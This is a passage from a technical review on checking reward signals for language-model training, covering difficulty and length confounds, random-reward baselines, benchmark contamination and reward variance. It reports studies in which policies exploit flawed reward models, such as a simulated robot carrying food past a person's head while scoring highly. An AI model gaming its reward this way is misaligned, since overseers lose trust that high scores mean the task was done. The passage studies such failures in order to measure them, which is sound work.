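Planted errors are better for this check than errors inferred by a model. *RLTHF* (2025) sends hard pairs to human annotators, and found that wrong labels were mixed in with those pairs. To evaluate the system more fairly, its developers trained a reward model on all the human labels, reversed every label that the model rejected, and treated the result as the truth. This reversed 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in a summarization dataset. Training on the changed labels gave better language models, so many of the corrections were probably right. But if the reward model misjudged a correctly labelled pair because it was difficult, that pair would also count as mislabelled.

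### Comparing with an independent measure of difficulty

The difficulty measure in test 4 must not come from the loss that produced the signal, or the two will share errors. For example, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, select mathematics problems for reinforcement learning by how strongly each one activates 46 attention heads (components of a language model) that seem to matter for reasoning. To check whether this signal was just an indirect measure of difficulty, they had the model attempt each problem four times. The signal explained 1.57 percent of the variance in success rate, a correlation of about 0.13.

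Length was a bigger problem. It explained 4.36 percent of the variance in success rate and had a correlation of 0.57 with the raw signal. About 44 percent of the problems in the signal's top tenth were also among the longest tenth. Chen and colleagues fitted a line predicting the signal from the logarithm of length, then subtracted the prediction from the signal. The correlation fell to 0.01 and the overlap to 11 percent, close to the 10 percent expected by chance. A developer working with preference pairs could do the same with the difference in length between the two responses.

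A signal can have a low correlation with difficulty and still depend on it, because correlation can miss a curved relationship. If the signal is highest for pairs of medium difficulty, as with GRPO groups in which half the outputs succeed, the correlation may be zero even though difficulty fully determines the signal. Plotting the average signal for each tenth of the difficulty range would reveal the curve.

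Noise in the difficulty measure also makes the correlation between difficulty and the signal look too small. If the correlation of 0.72 between Xiao and colleagues' two difficulty rankings is the reliability of each ranking, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.30 × √0.72 ≈ 0.25.

Small changes in the definition of difficulty can also matter. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared two similar definitions for training problems. One removed 5.0 percent of the usable training signal, and the other removed 27.6 percent. With five training runs for each, the resulting models differed by less than one percentage point, but the experiment was too small to show that they were equally good. Test 4 is therefore worth repeating with a second measure of difficulty, though different results needn't mean that the trained models would differ.

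### A floor and a ceiling

Training can improve a model even when the reward contains no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, cites an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Without the random-reward run, a developer would have credited the correct rewards with the whole 29.1-point gain.

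The cause is still in dispute. Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had already seen the benchmark. The Qwen model completed 54.6 percent of the problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper also found that the standard chat format lowered the untrained Qwen model's accuracy, so some of the apparent gain was only adaptation to the format. Other explanations involve the cap on probability ratios in GRPO. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some experiments found no consistent gain at all. Test 5 therefore needs a separate run with random rewards for each policy and benchmark, as well as an untrained model with its best prompt.

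In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used both controls. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 5,584 mathematics problems and changed only the training reward. Their proposed reward came from a judge of about 27 billion parameters that estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing the reference answer. They calibrated these estimates on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. A second judge used the same underlying model but took its probabilities directly from the next-token predictions. The floor was a coin toss, and the ceiling was a check against the answer key.

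| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) | Share of the gain from floor to ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | |
| Random | 72.8 | 0% |
| Next-token judge | 75.5 | 66% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8 | 98% |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 100% |

The calibrated judge beat the random reward by 4.0 points, with a 95 percent interval of 2.1 to 6.1, so the information in the reward clearly helped. Its 1.3-point lead over the next-token judge could be due to chance. Evaluating one checkpoint twice gave results almost a point apart, and each reward had only one training run. The experiment also covers only one small policy and only mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor's company built the judge.

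Difficulty affected the signal again when training used only the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. The judge's estimates were slightly too low on the full set, but on these problems they averaged 0.28 when only 17 percent of answers were correct. Changing the mix of problems changed what the judge's estimates meant, which is the failure test 1 is meant to detect. Accuracy reached 74.1 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for the answer key. There was no random run on the hard problems, so we can't tell how much of the 1.9-point gain over the untrained model came from the reward.

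The natural baseline for a scheduler is a random choice of pairs, and a stricter one is a meaningless signal computed the same way. Chen and colleagues tried both. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, accuracy was 83.8 percent after training on random problems, 85.8 percent with their best selection, and 85.7 percent when they selected problems using 46 randomly chosen heads. The real signal beat this random-head control by 1 to 2 points on two other benchmarks, but results varied widely between runs.

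To test a model that writes summaries or rubrics, a developer could shuffle the rewards among its outputs for the same pair. This keeps each pair's average reward, and so its difficulty, but removes all information about which output was better. If the model improves as much with shuffled rewards as with the real ones, the gain doesn't come from the quality of its outputs.

### Measuring the final policy

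A signal that is clean on every available pair can still train a bad policy, because the policy soon produces behaviour that the pairs don't cover. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with small reward models for simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained each model on 52,326 pairs and then trained a robot to maximise the model's scores.

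| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Robot's success with the reward model | Robot's success with the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models also scored these poor policies higher than the good ones, so weak training of the robot did not cause the failure. In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached from the front. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon in that direction rather than bringing it close to the mouth, and the robot carried the food past the person's head. Label noise made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high.

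Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, trace a similar failure in text to features that occur together in the training data. They built preference labels from two ratings of each response, one for truthfulness and one for following instructions. When the ratings were uncorrelated in training, accuracy was 69.3 percent on test pairs like those in training and 64.5 percent on pairs where the two ratings conflicted. When the training correlation was 0.9, accuracy dropped only slightly on the first kind of pair, to 67.6 percent, but fell to 57.8 percent on the conflicting pairs. The data came from UltraFeedback, where the correlation is 0.63.

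The people who supply preferences can cause the same problem. Users who care about harmlessness may write different prompts from users who want help, so a reward model can confuse the type of prompt with the user's aim. When the two always coincided in training, all three of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models fell below 55 percent accuracy on prompts of one type judged by the other aim. Ordinary held-out pairs wouldn't reveal this confusion because they contain the same coincidence. The mixes in test 1 should therefore vary difficulty and also separate features that usually occur together.

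Even a reward model that is accurate on the policy's own responses can train the policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the policy's likely responses. They call the spread of these scores the reward variance. The minimum time to reach a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles that minimum.

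In their experiments, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and treated a strong reward model as the ground truth. Compressing that model's scores without changing any ranking gave a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy and a variance of 0.111. It improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's responses correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. A correction for difficulty that also flattens the scores could therefore pass the first four tests and still slow training. High variance isn't enough either. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy but didn't produce the best policies, because its scores were inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies, so test 6 should use the policy that the developer intends to train.

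*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model's wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes has little effect, while scoring a common but mediocre response too low can speed up learning by keeping the policy from settling on it. Accuracy measures that account for this usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

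Studies of judges that write out their reasoning support the same conclusion. In *R-Align* (2026), a judge's accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the policy it trained, although the judges' accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 percent, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely. A score based on both accuracy and a check of the judge's reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality. *Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy. Training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model made answers longer and longer, while training with the 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

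The result of test 6 can also depend on when the developer stops training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. By step 460 it had dropped to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge. A developer should therefore compare policies at several points in training and choose the stopping rule before seeing the results.
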